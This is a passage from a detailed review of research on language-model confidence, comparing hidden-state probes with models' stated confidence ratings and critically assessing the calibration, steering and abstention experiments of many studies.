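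Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that the difference comes from how models report their confidence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with two prompts. The first asked only for an answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question and fitted a ridge probe to the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict the share that were right. The second prompt asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to solve the problem. Another ridge probe predicted the number the model would write.

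In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, the accuracy probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with measured accuracy. The probe's R-squared on test questions reached 0.55, compared with 0.85 for the probe that predicted stated confidence. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer (identical directions would give 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes "well-calibrated accuracy information" but that its stated confidence comes from a separate signal.

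A correlation of 0.80 doesn't establish calibration, and an R-squared of 0.55 leaves room for miscalibration too. For predictions with correlation r,

R-squared = r² − (r − k)² − b²

where k is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the outcomes, and b is the difference between their means divided by the outcomes' standard deviation. With r = 0.80, R-squared can't exceed 0.64. A value of 0.55 would leave 0.09 for errors of scale, enough for every prediction to be too high by 0.3 standard deviations. The two figures may come from different sets of questions, so this only illustrates how much miscalibration they could hide. Miao and Ungar recalibrated the probe with isotonic regression before they used its scores, and their comparison of ECEs leaves out the probe itself.

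The small cosine is also weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.017.

Two probes can produce highly correlated scores even if their weight vectors are at right angles. If the weight vectors are u and v, and the hidden states h have covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between the scores u · h and v · h is uᵀΣv. This is zero for every pair of vectors at right angles only if the numbers in the hidden state are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Suppose a hidden state had just two numbers, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. If one probe used only the first number and another used only the second, the cosine between their weight vectors would be 0, but their scores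 would have a correlation of 0.8.

Because comparing single vectors could miss shared structure, Miao and Ungar also tested ten directions for each target. The best-matched combinations of the top five directions had correlations of at most 0.40, mostly between 0.23 and 0.36. Removing all ten confidence directions from the hidden states left 72% to 96% of the accuracy probe's R-squared. These results are much better evidence than the cosine that the confidence and accuracy directions are separate. But accuracy was also harder to predict in these tests. The accuracy directions uniquely explained between 17% and 28% of its variance, depending on the layer.

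### Confidence before and after solving

A third prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. Miao and Ungar computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low stated confidence from the average for high stated confidence, and they computed an accuracy direction the same way. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21. With the combined prompt, the cosine was negative at every layer and fell to −0.63 at layer 15, so the hidden states for questions given high confidence tended to resemble those for questions the model gets wrong.

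Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that effort on a hard problem inflates confidence. Their design doesn't fit that name. They prompted the model to give its rating first and took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Reasoning can't have disturbed those states, so the reversal must come from the prompt.

Working through a problem first seems to help models rate their confidence more accurately. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their confidence before and after they solved problems from nine question sets covering facts, logic and mathematics. In nearly all settings, the later rating was better calibrated and ranked answers better, with the largest gains in mathematics.

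Kale also fitted linear probes to the hidden states of five open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, at the last token of each request for a rating. The model generates its rating from the final layer's state at that token. The table compares the probes with the stated ratings.

| Questions | Change in ECE, before solving | Change in ECE, after solving | Change in AUROC, before solving | Change in AUROC, after solving |
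|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | −0.18 | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Logic | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.07 |

Rescaling can't produce the gains in AUROC, so the hidden states contained information about errors that the stated confidence scores left out. This is consistent with a failure to report that information.

The ECE gains are less informative. Only the probes were trained on graded answers, and Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. If a model normally gets 90% of such questions right, a stated confidence of 0.9 will look overconfident on the selected set, while a probe learns the selected set's base rate during training.

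Some of the information that appears after a model solves a question can be predicted beforehand. Kale trained a ridge regression to predict, from the hidden state before solving, the score that a probe would give after solving. On factual questions, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.731 and an ECE of 0.133. An ordinary probe before solving had an AUROC of 0.696 and an ECE of 0.161, while the probe after solving had an AUROC of 0.756 and an ECE of 0.104. Training on a probe's scores worked better than training on grades, as it did when Xi and colleagues taught models to state those scores.

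### Changing the stated number from inside

If hidden states contain a better estimate than the model reports, researchers can try to make the model report it. One method is steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Miao and Ungar built their vector from 11 versions of the rating prompt that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they averaged the hidden states that led to ratings above 75, subtracted the average for ratings below 25, then averaged these differences over all questions. Adding the vector raised stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Mistral's average rating on the MATH problems was 65 without steering, and it went from 23 to 99 as the steering strength increased.

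They then chose a separate strength for each question. The recalibrated accuracy probe supplied a target for the average rating, and a curve fitted on other questions gave the strength that would reach it. The table shows the results on MATH, scored against accuracy over 50 samples.

| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Brier, unsteered | Brier, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
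| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

Recalibration without hidden states could have achieved much of this improvement. Shifting the scores in each bin by that bin's error lowers the Brier score by the average squared bin error, which is never less than the square of the ECE. For Qwen2.5-7B, this would lower the unsteered Brier score to 0.037 or less, about the same as steering. The corresponding upper limits are 0.036 for Mistral and 0.062 for Llama, so steering may have added information for those two models. Recalibration fitted on separate questions would do slightly worse than these figures.

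The experiment also can't show that the model had an estimate it was failing to report. The targets come from a probe trained on graded answers, and targets from any other good predictor, even one that used only the question's text, would also have improved the stated numbers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, intervened closer to the point where the model states its confidence. Their models solved a mathematics problem, gave an answer and then wrote "yes" or "no" in an "is_confident" field. Qwen3-4B wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time. The underlying estimate was weak, as the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of only 0.665, so a badly placed cutoff between "yes" and "no" could not be the only problem.

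Li and colleagues used a linear probe on the fixed text between the answer and the "yes" or "no" to detect signs that a confident answer was wrong. When the probe detected them, the method rescaled the outputs of attention heads, which move information between tokens, in the next four layers. The amount of rescaling was learned from graded answers. AUROC rose to 0.903, and ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.117. The method changed 82% of the "yes" ratings on wrong answers to "no", but also 11% of those on right answers. Gemma3-4B improved less, with AUROC rising from 0.768 to 0.817.

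AUROC rose so much for Qwen3-4B that information about errors must have been present just before the model stated its confidence. The method still needed graded answers to find and use that information.

### Information that gets lost or was never about the answer

Stated confidence may lose information because models use only a few different numbers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models' stated confidence, from 0 to 10, with the token probability each model gave to its chosen option on eight classification tasks. The study did not use hidden-state probes. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135.

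Internal and stated confidence tended to correlate more strongly when the stated numbers varied more, although more variation could also increase the distance between the two measures. Smaller base models often wrote mostly 8s or 10s, which gives many different probabilities the same label. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel".

Lost detail can't explain all the results. Placing criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the option probabilities. Models trained to follow instructions also had a higher ECE for stated confidence than base models did (0.287 compared with 0.191), although their correlations were no lower.

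An internal signal can clearly mark an error without estimating how likely the answer is to be correct. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted mistakes in arithmetic problems of two to four steps by replacing the result of an earlier step with a wrong number, such as one ten times too large. They then had models with 3 to 8 billion parameters continue. A linear probe distinguished the corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, and above 0.91 for kinds of mistake that were absent from its training. When the researchers asked the models for their confidence, the ratings fell at two extreme values, and answers with either value were wrong about equally often.

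The probe's score had almost no relation to whether the planted mistake spoiled the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53), so the gap between internal and stated confidence may not be a failure to report. A model that reported this signal faithfully would have revealed that an earlier step was wrong, but not how likely its answer was to be right.

The result for spoiled answers has two limits. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect corruption, so a probe trained on the outcomes might have done better. The models also solved few of the clean problems (23% to 31%, and less for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B), so there were few right answers for the mistakes to spoil.

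### Where the stated number comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence. Their prompt consisted of a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, in that order. The model then wrote its rating. Each token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the hidden state at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating.

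The rating nevertheless fell when the researchers replaced that hidden state with the one from another question on which the model had stated low confidence, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Making the same swap one token later had no such effect.

Another experiment blocked the flow of information between tokens. With a shortened prompt, blocking the flow from the question and answer to the colon changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking the flow from the line break to the colon changed about 21%. The model apparently forms the basis for its rating as it finishes the answer, then retrieves it when prompted for a number.

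The stored signal reflects more than token probability. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. If so, the evaluation was mediocre, since stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

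### Stated confidence as willingness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that a model's confidence rating reflects its readiness to stand by its answer. In the experiments, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a user or to reply "I don't know". The earlier prompts did not mention this choice.

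Stated confidence predicted the model's choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across four non-reasoning models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, the difference in AUROC ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 when models stated their confidence in words such as "almost certain". The difference was small for token probability (median 0.018). In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the choice better in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

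Kumaran points out that this difference alone isn't conclusive. If a model withdraws every answer with a confidence below 0.5, its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, even if that confidence is a genuine but imperfect estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. For the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted their choices (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a component tied to commitment and independent of the evidence for the answer.

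But that component could consist of the model's mistakes about correctness. Suppose every answer has the same token probability and a 60% chance of being right. The model estimates that chance as 0.8 for a random half of the answers and 0.4 for the rest, states these estimates as its confidence, and withdraws answers below 0.5. Its stated confidence then perfectly predicts which answers it withdraws and doesn't help predict which are correct, although it is still a (poor) estimate of correctness.

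Kumaran's test assumes that noise of this kind would not predict the choice, which is true if the noise enters only when the model writes its rating. But if the same faulty estimate drives both the rating and the choice, the test cannot distinguish a poor estimate of correctness from a willingness to commit. The experiment still shows that stated confidence contains something unrelated to correctness that persists into later behaviour.

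Probes on Gemma 4 31B suggest that its hidden states don't hold much more information about correctness than the model reports, at least on hard factual questions. Kumaran applied linear probes to the hidden state just after the answer, before the model saw the choice. One probe predicted the choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The model's stated confidence and token probability together predicted correctness about as well as the second probe. The questions came from SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts and is also where Xi and colleagues' probes had their lowest AUROCs.

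Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain and steered it towards higher or lower confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the most cautious setting and 7.0% at the most confident, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the steered quantity closely tracked correctness, accuracy should have been much higher on the third of questions that the model still answered at the most cautious setting.

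The steering vector came from questions on which the best answer led the abstention option by either a wide or a narrow margin, so it includes a preference for answering over abstaining. That preference, rather than confidence in the answer, could explain the vector's large effect on abstention.

A model's willingness to commit to an answer should also depend on the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing, then answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the penalty for several frontier models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), and neither stated confidence nor abstention responded as it should if the models were taking the penalty into account.

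An estimate of correctness should stay the same when only the penalty changes. The ratings did stay the same, so they fit an estimate of correctness better than a willingness to commit. But the models' decisions didn't change with the penalty either, so their willingness to commit may not involve weighing the penalty at all. Kumaran and colleagues found that models can follow a confidence cutoff stated in the prompt, though Gemma 3 27B did so only after the researchers reworded the instructions.

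### Closed models

None of these studies fitted probes to a closed model. Kale tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 through stated confidence alone. The ratings these models gave before answering had an average AUROC of 0.61 on facts, 0.61 on mathematics and 0.73 on logic, compared with 0.61, 0.59 and 0.56 for the open-weight models. The closed models had a clear advantage only on logic. Kumaran tested GPT-4o and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash through stated confidence and token probabilities.

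Outside researchers can test whether a closed model's stated confidence predicts its errors or its later choices, but only the company that holds the weights can test whether the model's hidden states contain a better estimate.

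## Whether the uncertainty belongs to the model or to the probe

A probe can be perfectly calibrated even if the language model has no estimate of its own chance of error. In the earlier example of capital cities and dates, a probe could learn the right scores, 0.9 and 0.5, from hidden states that encode only the topic, because both numbers come from the grades. If the researcher kept the same hidden states but used the grades for another model's answers, of which 60% and 80% were right, the probe would be calibrated for that other model.

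A probe that does well on new questions shows that hidden states predict errors. A stronger claim is that the model represents its own chance of error, meaning that its hidden states contain an estimate of this chance and not just facts about the question from which a probe can compute an estimate. To support this claim, researchers have to rule out other explanations of the probe's success. A still stronger claim is that the model uses the estimate, for example to decide whether to answer. To support that claim, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the model behaves differently.

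A probe can create an error signal that the model may not have. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a detector built from two probes, one that decodes the answer the model is about to give and one that decodes the correct answer. The detector predicts an error when the two answers differ, and it can work even if nothing in the model ever compares them.

### Controls for simpler explanations

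| What might explain the probe's success | Control |
|---|---|
| Chance patterns in the training data | Refit the probe on shuffled labels |
| The question's length or wording | Predict correctness from these features alone, or remove them from the hidden states |
| The question's topic and meaning | Fit the same kind of probe on vectors from a separate text encoder |
| The question's difficulty for language models in general | Fit it on another model's hidden states |
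| Information already in the model's output | Compare the probe with the output probabilities |

Refitting a probe many times on shuffled labels shows how high its AUROC could get by chance. This control is necessary but weak, because a probe that detected only the length of the question would also do better with the true labels than with shuffled ones.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested length directly. Qwen3-4B wrote programs for 444 tasks, and 40% of its first attempts passed their tests. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, so a probe could have profited from it. To remove length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicts each number h_j in the hidden state from the number of tokens L in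 the prompt, and kept only the remainder:

h′_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j · L)

The constants a_j and b_j came from the training tasks only. The probe's AUROC was 0.881 on the original hidden states and 0.842 on the remainders, so length explains only a small part of its success. This correction may not remove a curved relationship with length, but three nonlinear models that used only length had AUROCs of at most 0.657.

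The reported margins of error, about 0.01, are too small because they reflect only how much the result varied over 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new sample of that size, a standard formula gives a margin of about 0.035. Even with that margin, the gap between 0.842 and 0.657 is far too large to be due to chance.

Di Cicco's correction does not control for task difficulty. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, so a probe that detected only how hard a task looks would also pass the length test. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that difficulty for people is distinct from success for a model, but the two overlap enough to make difficulty a serious rival explanation.

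*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a test of difficulty in which a probe predicted a model's success on logic questions from its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The test used only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. But on 1,164 further questions, those probabilities combined with a few simple facts about the question did about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.05, a gain too uncertain to count as an improvement.

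A question's difficulty can't explain why the probe also ranked right answers to it above wrong ones. The visible text might explain this, because a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. Text can easily reveal the result, as it did in an earlier version of the experiment where the probe read everything before the line with the final answer. In one set of questions, 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then.

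### Reading another model's hidden states

A text encoder turns a question into a vector without trying to answer it, so the vector can't reflect any success or failure of the encoder's own. Another language model is a stricter comparison. If Qwen's hidden states predict Llama's errors as well as Llama's own hidden states do, Llama's probe may not have detected anything specific to Llama.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran both comparisons on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. All the probes used only the question. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage in predicting its success. Gemma-2-9B was an exception on factual questions, but its hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so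 they may simply encode questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models hid a real difference. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that detected Qwen's success would usually be correct about Llama too. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. The table covers an extended comparison that includes a fourth, larger model. It shows the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another language model, averaged over layers.

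| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models disagree | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, models disagree | MATH, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

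A small advantage appeared on factual questions but not in mathematics. It was absent in the early layers and grew from about a third of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think the advantage reflects whether the model retrieves a fact from memory, which differs between models, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself.

The advantage of about 5% that Ashuach and colleagues report is a share of the distance from the outside probe's AUROC to a perfect score, so it is even weaker than it sounds. Their figures imply that the three smaller models' own probes had average AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual questions where models disagreed. Selecting those questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If only Qwen got a question right, any sign of success in Qwen's hidden states is misleading evidence about Llama.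 That disadvantage would be evidence that hidden states contain some model-specific information, but it makes the gap between the probes a poor measure of how much.

### A model that always answered YES

Comparing a probe with the model's own output, the last control in the table, can remove most of the probe's apparent advantage. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. The 1,200 trials used 30 logical structures, each worded for 20 topics. Half the conclusions were valid. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually from a positive statement to a negative one or the reverse. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

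Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a logical structure that was absent from its training. They also applied several of the controls:

- In a test with shuffled labels, chance was a very unlikely explanation (p ≤ 0.001).
- The overlap in wording between premises and conclusion had an AUROC of 0.759.
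- A probe on a separate text encoder had an AUROC of 0.642.
- A probe on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises from the prompt.

The result without premises means that many invalid conclusions were implausible on their own. But some invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones, with two roles swapped. For these, removing the premises lowered AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so the hidden states must contain information about whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

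Most of this information also reached the output. Before a model answers, it assigns a number called a logit to each possible token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit margin is

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If the model must choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe or training. But it was positive in all 1,200 trials, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so its variation between trials never changed the answer.

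Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the structures and applied it to the remaining one. Answering YES only when the margin exceeded about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. At that threshold, YES has about 95% of the two words' combined probability. The median margin worked equally well as a threshold, and choosing it requires no labels, only knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They lowered the average margin to the threshold, mostly preserved the order of the trials by margin, and raised accuracy to 81.4%.

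| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one because 113 of its written responses contained neither YES nor NO, a problem that did not affect its margin.

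Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers reveal nothing:

- In the miscalibrated case, the margin ranks the trials well but the threshold is in the wrong place. One number repairs the answers.
- In the concealed case, a probe separates the trials but the margin does not. Only someone with access to the hidden states can recover the information.
- In the undetected case, neither the probe nor the margin separates the trials, so a linear probe has nothing to recover.

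Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated, meaning that its threshold was misplaced. The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's, a difference that measures the information missing from the margin. In the larger models, the difference fell to 0.010 and 0.008. Moving the threshold is equivalent to changing the constant in Platt scaling, but the experiment did not test whether probabilities matched observed frequencies.

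The threshold explanation also held in other settings. Across 90 combinations of five models and different prompts, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The explanation failed when the prompts replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. In one such case, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, an almost perfectly reversed ranking that no choice of threshold can correct.

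A maze task tested whether the method would find hidden knowledge where there was none. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone gave no clue, and a probe that saw only the position had an AUROC of 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which is close to the undetected case. For paths of two or three moves, which the model could partly follow, the margin had 0.59 and the probe 0.70. This gap of 0.118 was larger than in the logic task, so a probe can sometimes find noticeably more than the output contains.

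### Validity and error are different targets

These probes predicted whether a conclusion was valid, not whether the model's answer was correct. For Qwen3-0.6B, the two predictions are the same because the model always answers YES, so it is right exactly when the conclusion is valid. For a model that gives both answers, confidence in the answer is the validity score v when the model says YES and 1 − v when it says NO.

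A probe can classify validity accurately and still be useless for detecting the model's errors. A probe that copied the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts would classify 93.2% of the conclusions correctly but never disagree with the model. The actual probe classified 95.0% correctly, including 63% of the 82 that the model got wrong. By these figures, treating every disagreement as a warning would give about 52 true warnings and 30 false ones. That is useful error detection, but the AUROC of 0.989 doesn't show how many errors the probe would miss.

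The probes' advantage disappeared when models wrote their own conclusions, which is closer to how people normally use models. Villuri and colleagues compared the probes with ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness. Under keyword grading, the features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. Under stricter grading by two language models, the features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so their errors were visible in the text. For predictions made before the answer, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe.

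Keyword grades cause the same problem as the word-overlap grades that Srey and colleagues tested, and Villuri and colleagues found that the false signal persists on new kinds of question. A high AUROC in ordinary generation is therefore not evidence of hidden knowledge until the researcher has compared it with what is visible, though hidden states may still contain information about errors there.

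### What hidden states add to the output

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) compares internal and external signals on ordinary questions. It distinguishes four places to look for uncertainty: the updates that individual components write to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the distribution of meanings among sampled answers. The model computes each from the one before, so information can be lost at each step but not gained.

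To measure the loss, they started with features of 20 sampled answers and added the other kinds of information one at a time. The table shows the AUROC for predicting correctness with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Information | TriviaQA, Qwen | TriviaQA, Llama | PopQA, Qwen | PopQA, Llama | MMLU, Qwen | MMLU, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 | 0.796 | 0.768 |
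| Token probabilities added | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 | 0.803 | 0.773 |
| Hidden states added | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Component updates added | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 | 0.807 | 0.775 |

Hidden states improved AUROC for Qwen by 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.036 on PopQA (another set of factual questions), but by less than 0.01 in every other case. Qwen's base version gained almost nothing, so instruction training may have moved some information about errors out of the output. The hidden states helped most with confident errors, which users are least likely to notice.

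Liang and colleagues also split the hidden state into directions that strongly affect the output and directions that barely do. The weak directions predicted correctness well by themselves but added almost nothing when combined with the strong ones. A probe that succeeds on the weak directions may therefore be detecting a copy of information that the output already shows. Because the researchers did not change the hidden states, their results are evidence of where the information is available but not of what the model does with it.

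*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found mixed results with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to earlier hidden states to get token predictions. On TriviaQA, logit-lens features predicted correctness more accurately than raw hidden states for three Llama models, by 2 to 10 percentage points, but less accurately for one Gemma and two Qwen models, by 1 to 3 points. The comparison probably understates what the hidden states contain, because the classifier was a random forest, which splits the data on one number at a time and may miss a signal spread over thousands of numbers.

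### Truth or recall?

A probe could pass all these controls and still respond to something other than the chance of error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about a subject. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago can use that association to say, correctly, that he taught there or, wrongly, that he was born there. If hidden states reflect only the strength of the association, they will look alike for both answers.

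Researchers had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual statements. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classified the error as associated with the subject. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from right answers.

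| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A score can have this weakness and still do well on average. Suppose a score perfectly separated Llama's unassociated errors from its other answers but couldn't distinguish associated errors from right answers. It could give 0 to the unassociated errors and 0.71 to everything else, because 3,506 of the other 4,912 answers were right. Its calibration error would be zero and its AUROC 0.92, but it would give "Obama was born in Chicago" the same score as a true statement. Associated errors were also most common for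 popular subjects, which people are presumably more likely to ask about.

One reply to the recall objection is that the probe's AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, while popularity and token probability were at chance on the same answers. The hidden states must therefore contain some information about correctness beyond these two signs of recall. Another is that the task is harder because associated errors are defined as wrong answers that depend on the subject as strongly as right answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this definition makes similar attention patterns unsurprising. They point to similar results from altering the hidden states of the subject and the last token, but attention connects these tokens, so the tests are not fully independent.

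*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that the signal has sources besides recall. The researchers fitted probes on 12 models to detect wrong answers, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. Some answers' scores changed sharply, while others barely changed. The stable scores also stayed much the same when the researchers deleted the question, so they must have depended on the text of the answer. Stable scores were more common for obscure subjects, where the model has little to recall.

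Part of this pattern would have a simpler explanation if blocking the question made the probe rate every answer as likely wrong. Only the ratings of answers previously rated as likely right could then change much, and those answers will tend to be accurate ones about well-known subjects. One of Luo and colleagues' tests counts against this explanation. They used only right answers and replaced the question's key words with those of another question, and the answers that had been sensitive to blocking were still more sensitive than the others. But even if the answer's text is a separate source of information, another reader could use it too, so it is weak evidence that the model represents its own uncertainty.

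### Changing the hidden states

A model can hold information that its answer does not reflect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a task with about 50 candidate answers. In the trials that the model got wrong, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right candidate 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. A model could likewise hold an estimate of its error without using it, so only an intervention can show whether the model uses the estimate.

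In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) looked for a part of the model that adjusts its confidence. They applied the logit lens to every layer of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, as it answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Accuracy rose from about layer 22 and levelled off by layer 26, but ECE kept rising until about layer 28, then fell towards the end. The model's answers were mostly settled by layer 26, after which it became overconfident and then less so. Three other models showed similar trends.

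They then defined a "calibration direction" as the average direction in which the last three layers move the hidden state:

ĉ = (c₂₉ + c₃₀ + c₃₁)/3, with c_i = (A_i − A_{i−1})/|A_i − A_{i−1}|

Adding a small multiple of the direction ĉ to A_i, the hidden state after layer i, lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, but the direction found in Phi-2 did not carry over to Mistral or Llama 2.

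This is causal evidence that something inside Phi-2 can change its confidence without changing its answers. The researchers added the same vector every time, so it is not evidence of a separate estimate for each question. The model normalizes the size of the hidden state before computing its output, so adding a common vector can shrink the differences between the options, much as temperature scaling would. That would lower an overconfident model's ECE even if the model had no information about which answers were wrong. A change in AUROC would be better evidence of such information than a change in ECE.

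The best evidence that models use confidence comes from experiments in which Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B and changed how often it abstained. By their analysis, 67% of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence in the answer options, and 26% from a change in its policy for abstaining. So confidence affected whether the model abstained. However, they measured this confidence from the model's output probabilities. Miao and Ungar found that steering can also change stated confidence, but neither result shows that the model uses the signal that a correctness probe detects.

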